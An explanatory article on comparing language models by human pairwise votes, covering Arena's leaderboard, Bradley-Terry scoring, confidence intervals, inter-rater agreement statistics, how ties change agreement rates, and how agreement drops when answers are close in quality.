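# Comparing two strong language models by human judgment: agreement, ties and the number of votes needed

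## What a side-by-side comparison records and how it becomes a score

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads answers to the same prompt from two language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and says which is better, or that neither is. Developers and researchers rely on such judgments because most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a retirement speech, has no answer key that a computer could mark it against. Comparing answers also avoids a problem with grading each one out of ten, which is that two people who think equally well of an answer may give it different grades. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give roughly this reason in *Chatbot Arena* for using comparisons on the site they built, which became the best-known public voting site. They say that a consistent grading rubric is hard to set with so many raters.

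That site is now called Arena. It began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by a group called LMSYS. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post, ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes. The project later became a company, LMArena, which announced in January 2026 that it was shortening its name to Arena. Anyone can use the site for free. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

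### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a visitor asks for a short speech for a colleague's retirement. The site picks two models and shows their speeches side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". If the visitor can't choose yet, they can keep talking to both models before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the four buttons on the 2023–24 site: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It then draws a new pair for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains.

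Voters see the models' names only after voting, because a voter who knew that one response came from a famous company might judge the company instead. For the same reason, Arena ignores votes cast after seeing the names, and Chiang and colleagues used keyword filters to drop conversations in which a model revealed its identity.

Each comparison is saved only as a single line in a log. The release that Chen and colleagues studied has about 1.8 million such lines. Each line records the two models, the verdict, the time, a scrambled identifier for the voter, the language of the prompt, the lengths of the prompt and answers, and some labels for the type of request. It doesn't include the prompt, the answers, or the voter's reasons, which nobody asked for.

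A vote for A or B is a decisive vote. The other two buttons both produce a tie in the broad sense that neither model wins, but they mean different things. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who has a minimum standard and presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls short of it. That is an absolute judgment, whereas a vote for A or B is relative. A can therefore win with a bad answer if B's is worse, and a "both are bad" vote doesn't record which answer was worse.

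### The same judgment, for training and for ranking

Companies also pay people to make these comparisons for use in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects human choices between answers and trains a second program, the reward model, to predict them. The developer then uses the reward model's predictions to train the chatbot. Lambert describes how developers buy the choices in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF. A contract of around $500,000 is considered small. The vendor's raters work from long written instructions, and the vendor delivers their labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches.

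Paid raters often grade how much they prefer one answer over the other. A five-step scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. An early eight-step scale had no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. Lambert notes that developers have usually reduced these grades to a binary preference before training the reward model. The preferred answer can still be wrong if the other answer was worse.

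On Arena, by contrast, unpaid volunteers write their own prompts and vote by whatever standard they like. A single bad label also does more harm in training than on a leaderboard. Training uses each label to teach which of two particular answers is better, so a wrong label teaches the wrong preference. A leaderboard uses only the average of the votes. Random errors pull the better model's win rate towards 50 percent, which makes the gap harder to detect, but they don't reverse the order.

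The two overlap, though. Companies sometimes show ordinary users of their chat applications two answers and ask them to pick one, and may use the picks for either purpose. Arena shares conversation data with the developers whose unreleased models it tests.

### Item margin and model margin

A comparison can be "close" on a single prompt or across all prompts. The *item margin* for a pair of answers to one prompt is the share of a large group of readers who prefer model A's answer to model B's, minus one half. It is +0.40 if 90 percent prefer A's answer, 0 if readers split evenly, and −0.40 if only 10 percent prefer it. Averaging the item margins over all the prompts gives the *model margin*, which equals A's win rate against B minus one half.

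Here are three invented cases with four prompts each, leaving ties aside. The first four rows give the share of raters who prefer A's answer.

| | Clear winners that cancel out | No winner anywhere | A slight lean to A everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a script | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Explain a tax form | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Write a limerick | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Plan a weekend trip | 10% | 50% | 60% |
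| **A's overall win rate** | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| **Model margin** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Chance that two raters of the same pair agree** | 82% | 50% | 52% |

The models split the votes 50–50 in both cases. In the first, every prompt has a clear winner, while in the second, the raters' choices are effectively random. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the total alone, 50 wins each from 100 votes, but the difference matters to someone who mostly needs scripts fixed.

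The bottom row shows the difference in how often two raters agree, meaning that both prefer A or both prefer B. With an item margin of *m*, they agree with probability ½ + 2*m*². Because *m* is squared, margins of +0.40 and −0.40 both raise agreement, but they cancel in the model margin. An overall 50–50 split therefore doesn't show that people see no difference between the answers. In the third case, A beats B by 60 to 40, yet two raters agree on any given prompt barely more often than chance, so low agreement doesn't show that the models are equal.

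To measure an item margin, several people must judge the same two answers. This rarely happens on Arena, because the person who wrote the prompt casts the only vote on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes one released set of votes, reports that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models either. Arena's data are therefore good for measuring model margins but nearly useless for measuring item margins.

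A model margin also depends on the mix of prompts. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge instead of people. GPT-4 won 96.7 percent of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3 percent on film recommendations. The model margin between these two models could therefore be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.47, depending on what people ask.

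### From votes to one score per model

With only two models, the win rate could serve as the score. But Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard on 22 November, with 9,241,799 votes. Those models form 90,951 pairs, so even an equal spread would leave only about 100 votes per pair, and many pairs can never be compared directly because one model was retired before the other existed.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, gets round the problem with a strong assumption: each model has one number, and the chance that it beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. If model A stands *D* points above model B on Arena's scale, the probability *p* that A wins is

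*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

This is the curve used in chess Elo ratings, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Smaller gaps translate as follows:

| Gap in points | Win rate of the higher model | Model margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.14 |
| 70 | 59.9% | 0.10 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 0.04 |
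| 5 | 50.7% | 0.01 |

A five-point lead means about seven more wins per thousand votes than an even split. We can call two models near-tied if their model margin is 0.10 or less, a gap of about 70 points. This limit is generous and includes much of the field. In the scores Arena showed on 18 November 2026, about seventy models were within 70 points of the leader.

The assumption lets votes on one pair of models help predict results for another. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 above C and should win about 76 percent of the time, even if no one has ever compared A with C. A computer finds the scores by searching for the numbers that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. Adding 50 points to every model's score would change none of the predictions, so a score of 1,527 has meaning only relative to other models' scores. Arena calls the usual conversion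 to a chess-like range "purely cosmetic".

The site first used Elo ratings. Elo adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so recent games weigh more. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve. LMSYS's second *Chatbot Arena* post (December 2023) announced a switch to Bradley-Terry, which uses the whole history at once and ignores its order. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The team also stopped pooling two versions of GPT-4 under one name. The older version scored 1,201 and the newer one 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57 percent win rate for the older version.

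Arena samples publicly available models with mostly equal probability, but it makes exceptions, so some models get more votes than others. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the calculation reweights the votes so that these exceptions don't bias the scores. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed.

Giving each model a single score is a simplification. Single scores can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and they give a gap of zero for both of the first two columns of the invented example. Chiang and colleagues point out that the statistics remain valid even if the Bradley-Terry assumption is false, as long as the formula for the uncertainty allows for this. The score is then the best one-number summary of a more complicated set of win rates.

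### How far to trust the number

Any score from votes is an estimate, since other voters would have produced a slightly different one. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. If model A wins 55 of 100 decisive votes, the interval for its win rate runs from about 45 to 65 percent, so model B could easily be the better one.

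LMSYS used the bootstrap to compute confidence intervals for Bradley-Terry scores. It drew many random samples from the original votes, with repeats allowed, recomputed the scores for each sample and measured how much they varied. LMArena's current published software uses a direct formula instead. Chiang and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated votes, where they knew the true scores, and found that the intervals contained those scores about as often as they should.

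On 18 November, Google models held the top two places on the leaderboard, one at 1526±10 on 4,273 votes and the other at 1522±5 on 20,779. The second model's interval was half as wide because it had nearly five times as many votes, and the width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. The lead was four points, with an uncertainty of about eleven if the two errors are treated as independent, so nobody could tell from these votes which model was better. Arena also turns the intervals into a rank spread, the range of places a model might really hold.

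These intervals account only for random sampling error. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. If such people have unusual tastes, another million of their votes will narrow the interval without correcting for those tastes.

### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two raters of the same pair give the same verdict. Taken raw, it flatters the raters, because two people who never read the answers and picked A or B at random would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

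κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Two raters who agree on 70 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent, have a kappa of 0.20/0.50, or 0.40.

Chance agreement isn't always 50 percent, though. Chiang and colleagues had two experts judge answers from GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the experts agreed 79.4 percent of the time, which sounds solid. But one expert's verdicts gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 82.5 percent, and the other's gave it 89.4. Two people choosing blindly at those rates would both pick GPT-4-Turbo 73.8 percent of the time and both pick its rival 1.9 percent, which makes about 75.6 percent in all. Kappa is then 0.038/0.244, or about 0.16. (This is rough, since it ignores ties.)

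That kappa is very low partly because of how the verdicts are recorded. If researchers record them as "left" or "right" instead, with the models on random sides of the screen, each expert picks left about half the time. Chance agreement then falls to 50 percent, and kappa rises to about 0.59 from the same judgments. The low kappa reflects a harder test, which is whether the experts agree on the exceptions when both nearly always prefer GPT-4-Turbo. Mostly they don't. A kappa for a lopsided pair of models is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers coded the verdicts.

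Studies with more than two raters often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. It can be calculated even if some raters skipped some of the pairs. It also works with graded scales, where it can count "A slightly better" against "B slightly better" as a smaller disagreement than "A much better" against "B much better".

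## What agreement of 60 to 75 percent between raters means

When two people compare the same pair of chatbot answers, they typically pick the same one 60 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they chose at random. The share of raters who favor the same answer can be higher than the agreement rate. If every pair of answers in a study were equally hard to judge, 73 percent agreement would mean that about 84 percent of raters favored the same answer. The studies behind these figures also counted agreement in different ways, which can change the rate by more than 20 points for the same votes.

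### The published rates

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained these labelers and kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. To calculate agreement, the researchers counted only which summary each person preferred, and left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Two labelers agreed 72 percent of the time. Two researchers agreed 73 percent of the time, but about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the disagreement probably came from one reader missing what another had noticed, though people can also give in during a discussion without being persuaded.

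Training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, required judgments on a much wider range of requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. The screening test partly measured how often contractors agreed with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. Oddly, a second, unscreened group from the same vendors agreed with each other more often than the screened contractors did.

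*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reported a lower figure. Bai, Jones and colleagues compared their own choices with those of crowdworkers on about 320 pairs and found about 63 percent agreement, which they called poor. They had selected the crowdworkers for how well they wrote, without checking whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. The researchers also suspected that the sample was bad, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

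*AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports 66 percent agreement among 16 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The team had picked them from 34 candidates because they agreed with the team's own judgments. This is how often one worker matched the majority of three others, which is easier than matching one other person.

More recent projects collect several judgments on every pair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each one. Raters could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid. Kappa, weighted so that larger disagreements count for more, was 0.489. The team then kept the three most similar votes on each pair, dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which those three were still far apart, and dropped a further 22 percent whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878. That may be a sensible way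 to clean training data, but only the first figure measures how much the raters agreed, because the second was calculated from votes selected for their agreement.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected comparisons of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts, from a pool of 16 with at least a master's degree, judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428. This equals 2 × 0.714 − 1, as expected when raters choose each of two options about equally often, which makes chance agreement 50 percent. Kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.348 on the arts, which the same formula converts to raw agreement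 of about 75 and 67 percent.

| Study | Who is compared with whom | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler with labeler | Left out | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler with researcher, one subset | Left out | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labeler with labeler | Encouraged; counting rule not stated | 73% screened, 77% unscreened |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworker with researcher | Left out, with the weakest preferences | 63% |
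| *AlpacaFarm* | One worker with the majority of three | No tie option | 66% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rater with rater | No tie option | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Lv and colleagues | Expert with expert | No tie option | 71% |

### From an agreement rate to a majority

On a pair of answers with an item margin of *m*, two raters drawn at random agree with probability ½ + 2*m*², because both choose A with probability (½ + *m*)² and both choose B with probability (½ − *m*)². The agreement rate for a whole study is the average over all its pairs:

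expected agreement = ½ + 2 × (average of *m*²)

Running this backwards takes an assumption, because many different sets of margins have the same average square. The simplest assumption is that all pairs are alike, with the same share of raters on the majority side. That share is then

majority share = ½ + √((agreement − ½) / 2)

For 73 percent agreement, the fraction under the root is 0.115 and its square root is 0.34, which gives 84 percent. At the other extreme, all raters agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

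| Agreement rate | If all pairs are alike: raters on the majority side | If pairs are either obvious or coin tosses: share of obvious pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 20% |
| 73% | 84% | 46% |
| 75% | 85% | 50% |

The same 73 percent agreement could mean that every pair has a clear favorite, with a minority of raters preferring the other answer, or that more than half of the pairs have no favorite at all. Two votes per pair can't show which is closer to the truth, but extra votes can.

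Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared judgments on part of their data to try this. A single labeler matched a researcher 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labelers matched one 77 percent of the time. If every pair had been either obvious or a coin toss, the majority would have done no better than a single labeler, because everyone already agrees on the obvious pairs and nobody can predict a coin toss. If all pairs had been alike, the formula gives 78 percent for the majority. So for most pairs, most raters seem to have preferred the same summary, though some disagreed. This is weak evidence, since the calculation treats labelers and researchers as one population and the rates have errors of a few points.

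In the earlier example, where raters leaned 60–40 toward the better model on every prompt, that lead raised agreement only 2 points above chance. The average of *m*² equals the square of the model margin plus the variance of the item margins. So if raters comparing two models with the same overall lead agreed 73 percent of the time, the other 21 points would have to come from differences between prompts.

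The formula assumes raters drawn at random. Two particular people can agree more or less often than it predicts, for instance because of lasting differences in taste. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots respond to people's emotions, had three raters. Two pairs agreed on 61 and 63 percent of comparisons, while the third agreed on 49 percent, no better than chance. The average of 57.6 percent doesn't describe any of the pairs well. With so few raters, replacing one person could move the average by several points.

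### What happens to the ties

The formula doesn't account for ties. If raters can call a tie, whoever calculates agreement has to decide whether one rater's "A is better" and another's "tie" count as agreement.

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two people on each pair. The raters could choose "no preference", and did so 20 percent of the time. Roughly how the votes divided per hundred pairs can be reconstructed from the published percentages, and the same votes can then be scored under four rules. In the table, 1 means that a pair counts as agreement, 0 that it counts as disagreement, and a dash that it is excluded.

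| What the two raters chose | Pairs per 100 | Tie against win is disagreement | Tie against win earns half a point | Tie against win is agreement | Drop every pair with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both a tie | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| One tie, one winner | 22 | 0 | ½ | 1 | – |
| Opposite winners | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agreement rate** | | 59% | 70% | 81% | 72% |
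| **Expected by chance** | | 36% | 52% | 68% | 50% |
| **Kappa** | | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Depending on how ties are counted, the same votes give raw agreement anywhere from 59 to 81 percent. Kappa varies much less, because a rule that gives more credit for ties also raises the agreement expected from random answers. This is a good reason to report a chance-corrected figure alongside the raw one, and to state the rule for ties in either case.

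The rule for counting ties can even change which rating format looks more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had the same people rate each answer separately from one to five, and turned those ratings into preferences. If one rater calling a tie and another picking a winner counts as disagreement, direct comparison looks more reliable, with 59 percent agreement versus 54 percent for separate ratings. Counting it as agreement reverses the order, to 81 percent for direct comparison and 86 percent for separate ratings. The kappas are 0.40 and 0.38, which fits their conclusion that they had no evidence for preferring either format.

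Published studies use several of these rules. Stiennon and colleagues dropped ties, which removes pairs on which at least one person had no preference, so the remaining pairs are probably easier. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of openly available chatbots, used the half-point rule and found 72 percent agreement on 119 examples, the same number as Stiennon and colleagues. On the votes in the table, these two rules give results only about two points apart. But a study that counted a tie against a win as disagreement could have reported a number in the low 60s for equally consistent raters.

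Raters also differ in how often they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, one rater never chose a tie and another chose it 25.7 percent of the time. Raters who chose ties more often tended to agree less with the group.

### Why rates from different datasets don't compare

Anthropic's crowdworkers are near the bottom of the published agreement rates and OpenAI's contractors are at the top, but the studies differ in several ways that could each account for ten points, so the list is not a reliable ranking of the raters. Ties can't explain this gap, since Anthropic left them out of its dataset.

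The agreement rate depends on whether each rater is compared with one other rater or with the rest of the group. The formula implies that *AlpacaFarm*'s workers would have agreed between 62 and 66 percent of the time if compared one to one. That is about the same as Anthropic's 63 percent, although *AlpacaFarm*'s published figure is higher. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following with four raters on each pair, reports 67.0 percent, but it also compares each rater with the rest of the group.

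Agreement also depends on the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict agreed 61.65 percent of the time. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. An answer can be both helpful and unsafe, and a single question leaves each rater to decide which matters more. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed on 70 percent of pairs when judging helpfulness and 86 percent when judging harmlessness. The same students made both kinds of judgment, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference.

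Subject matter has a similar effect. Agreement in *HREF* ranges from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across eleven kinds of task, which covers nearly the whole usual range even though all the raters were recruited the same way. Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared, because people agree less when the answers are close. Lv and colleagues showed their experts only the best two reports on each question, so their 71.4 percent comes from a harder test than a random sample of pairs would have been.

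The agreement expected by chance can also differ between studies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an author and a hired labeler each picked the best of four summaries and agreed 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Two people checking test material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, agreed on 97.75 percent of one set of judgments. Both had approved nearly everything, so chance would have given 97.77 percent, and kappa was −0.01.

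More expertise and more time don't reliably raise agreement above the usual 60 to 75 percent. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from real workplace tasks, had people from the relevant occupation compare finished pieces of work. Each comparison took them over an hour on average, and they agreed 71 percent of the time. Expertise may still help, because professional documents may be harder to judge than a chatbot's replies, and less qualified people might have done much worse.

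Agreement rates are safest to compare within one study, where the same people judge under the same rules. A difference of five or ten percentage points between studies is weak evidence of which raters were better.

### What agreement limits in a trained model

Developers often train a reward model on one label per pair and then test it on other labels of the same kind. The formula shows that the model can score above 73 percent on this test even if people agree with each other only 73 percent of the time.

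When test labels come from single raters, a model that always picks the answer most people favor still loses a point whenever the rater was in the minority. Its expected score is the average majority share, which is the ceiling for any model. With 73 percent agreement, this ceiling is 84 percent if the majority is the same size on every pair, and 73 percent if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The agreement rate is therefore the lowest possible ceiling. A person who tries to match another person does worse than this model because that person is sometimes in the minority too.

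Lv and colleagues overlook this when they call their experts' 71.4 percent agreement a "practical upper bound". Their best model matched the experts' verdicts on 65.7 percent of test pairs, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But their test labels are majority votes of three experts, which are more predictable than single votes. If all pairs were equally ambiguous, about 83 percent of experts would take the majority side on each, and a vote of three would match that side 92 percent of the time. The real ceiling could be anywhere from 71 to 92 percent, so their model might have had anywhere from 6 to 26 points left to gain.

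A model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, even without superhuman judgment. In *AlpacaFarm*, one GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three workers 68 percent of the time, while a fourth worker matched it 66 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from crowdworkers. Training on many people's choices averages out some of their individual noise. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an AI judge had a kappa of 0.59 with an individual expert, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The paper rightly describes this as alignment with a noisy panel, not as superiority to it.

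Another common way to estimate the ceiling is to compare single raters with a group's combined verdict. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) does this across a range of language tasks and warns that models may exceed the estimate. This can happen because the comparison still includes a single rater's noise.

Reward models can learn from preference labels even when many of them are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30 percent of the labels in four preference datasets. Reward models trained on the altered data kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. By comparison, if all pairs are alike and raters agree 73 percent of the time, only about 16 percent of labels go against the majority. As long as the errors are random, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones, and a model that sees enough similar examples can learn the correct preference.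 The noise mainly made the models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities towards 50 percent.

Errors that raters share are more dangerous, because they don't cancel out. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to give higher scores to answers with dead links, and it will then do well when tested on labels from the same crowdworkers. Shared errors can't be detected from the agreement rate, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

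*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's agreement with human labels can be a lower bound on its true accuracy. With two options, this holds if the model is right more than half the time on the items where the human label is wrong. That is usually the case when the human errors come from careless clicking. It isn't when the model shares its raters' preference for answers with dead links, because the model then tends to be wrong on the same pairs as they were.

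## How agreement changes when both answers are good

People agree less often about which answer is better when the two answers are close in quality. Several studies support this, although some of them measured agreement between people and a machine judge. There is little evidence for the separate claim that people agree less because both answers are good. No published study appears to have tested that claim directly by improving both answers, keeping the difference in quality fixed, and checking whether people agree less often.

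*Closeness* is how similar two answers are in quality, and *level* is how good they both are. They are easy to confuse because good answers are often close, but good answers can also differ in quality. Two scripts may both do the job while one takes a second and the other an hour. Bad answers can also be close, as when two scripts crash on the same line.

### Early evidence on closeness

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open models of that name, reports this pattern. The researchers compared their chat models with several rivals on about 4,000 prompts, and three people judged each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. They measured reliability with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works with graded scales.

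Reliability ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models were compared. It was near the bottom of that range when the two models had similar win rates. The largest Llama 2 model, for instance, won 36 percent of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5 percent and lost the rest. Reliability was near the top when one model was clearly better. For example, a smaller Llama 2 model won more than 75 percent of its comparisons with Falcon, an open model of about the same size.

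Part of this difference may come from the statistic. Gwet's method assumes less chance agreement when most verdicts are the same. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and 80 percent of raters prefer model A on every prompt. Two raters then agree 68 percent of the time. If chance agreement is set at 50 percent, the chance-corrected agreement is 0.36. The simplest version of Gwet's formula sets chance agreement at 32 percent, which gives 0.53. This only matters if the researchers recorded verdicts by model and not by side of the screen.

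For each pair of answers in the training data, Meta's raters chose the better one and said how much better it was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta then checked how often its reward models picked the same answer as the rater.

| How much better the rater found the chosen answer | Helpfulness: reward model picks the same answer | Safety: reward model picks the same answer |
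|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

On pairs that the rater could barely tell apart, the reward models did little better than chance. Reward models can fail for reasons unrelated to human disagreement, so this result doesn't measure it, but the researchers also report that people agreed more often on the more distinct pairs. For the next generation, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained only on pairs in the top two grades and discarded the similar ones.

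Agreement changes more steeply in the best-known result of this kind. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions. The models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a much weaker early model from Meta. GPT-4 judged the same answers, and with ties left out, its verdicts agreed with the human ones about 70 percent of the time for the most evenly matched models and nearly 100 percent for the least evenly matched.

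Some of that slope follows from arithmetic. If GPT-4 and the human raters each favor the stronger model on 95 percent of questions, they can disagree on at most 10 percent of them. When the models are evenly matched, much more disagreement is possible, though not inevitable.

The study also reports that people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time when ties counted and 81 percent when they didn't, but it doesn't break these figures down by the gap between models. The higher figure is above the usual 60 to 75 percent, probably in part because of the wide spread between the six models. Agreement looks less impressive after correcting for chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalyzed the human votes and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478.

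Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted pairs of summaries by how much people agreed on which was better. The pairs summarized Reddit posts and came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and many people had judged some of them. On one pair, about a road trip, 22 people split 11 to 11. On another, all 22 rejected a summary that described a woman's boyfriend as married but left out that he had separated from his wife.

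They then trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the most agreement, those with the least, a spread of both, and a random sample. The model trained on the pairs with the least agreement learned most slowly and was clearly the worst at predicting other people's choices. The model trained on the spread was the best.

Gooding and Mansoor argue that how much people agree depends largely on the difference in quality. That is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it, because they had no measure of that difference apart from the votes. An 11–11 split could mean that the two summaries are equally good, or that they are good in different ways and readers are evenly divided over which matters more.

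### Newer evidence, and what it measures

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for agreement between people. It covers systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports. Five experts read sets of three reports on the same question, drawn from a pool of six systems, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers turned the medals into 600 pairwise comparisons, with two experts judging each one.

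The experts agreed on 55.0 percent of all comparisons. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the calculation for smaller groups of systems, which they chose from the final human ranking.

| Systems included | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and an automated score |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three clearly different ones (ranked 1st, 3rd and 6th) | 64.1% | 71.4% |
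| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

Agreement between experts rose by 9 points when the researchers kept only three clearly different systems, and by 18 when they kept only the best and the worst. This supports Hwang and colleagues' claim that people agree less when systems are close in quality. But the experts agreed on the best two systems, which were next to each other in the ranking, about as often as on the whole set. Agreement with the automated score did fall when only the best systems were kept.

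These numbers are also imprecise. Six systems form 15 pairs, so if the systems appeared equally often, each pair had about 40 comparisons. The figure for any one pair is then uncertain by around 15 points in either direction. The numbers are partly circular too, because the experts' own votes decided which systems counted as distinct, and two systems rank far apart partly because people agree on which is better.

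The 55 percent is low partly because Hwang and colleagues counted it as disagreement when one expert called a tie and another picked a winner. They say that giving half credit in those cases raises agreement to 82.9 percent. That can't be right, because half credit on all of the remaining 45 percent of comparisons would add only 22.5 points. If they gave full credit instead, which would fit the figure, the experts picked opposite winners on only about 17 percent of comparisons, and much of their disagreement was about whether a difference was big enough to matter.

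*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has more data, but on a different kind of agreement, between a model's scores and people's choices. AI agents rebuilt 1,000 figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides, and GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100. People saw the original figure with two reconstructions and chose the better one or called a tie. The researchers then checked how often the higher-scoring slide had won in the 2,990 human verdicts that named a winner.

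| Gap between the two scores | Human verdicts | Agreement, scores from one run | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The counts are for the single run. Agreement between the machine judge and people rises from about 50 percent to 87 percent as the gap between the judge's scores for the two slides grows. A slide's score moved by about three points from one run to the next, so a gap of under two points is often noise. Averaging three runs raised agreement at every size of gap, so some of the disagreement in the single-run column came from the judge's inconsistency rather than the difficulty of the choice.

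The judge and the people also used somewhat different criteria. A quarter of the judge's points were for how easy the slide was to edit, whereas people mostly rewarded how it looked. In two of the five cases where the same agent worked in two different ways, people preferred the version the judge had scored lower on average. Two slides with nearly equal totals from the judge might therefore look quite different to a person.

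Fan and colleagues give one overall figure for agreement between people, 59 percent, and point out that the judge did better, at 72 percent. The comparison is probably unfair to the people. If two people agree on only 59 percent of decisive verdicts, the ceiling formula implies that no judge should match people's verdicts more than about 71 percent of the time. It's more likely that only the 59 percent figure includes ties, although sampling error could also explain the one-point excess.

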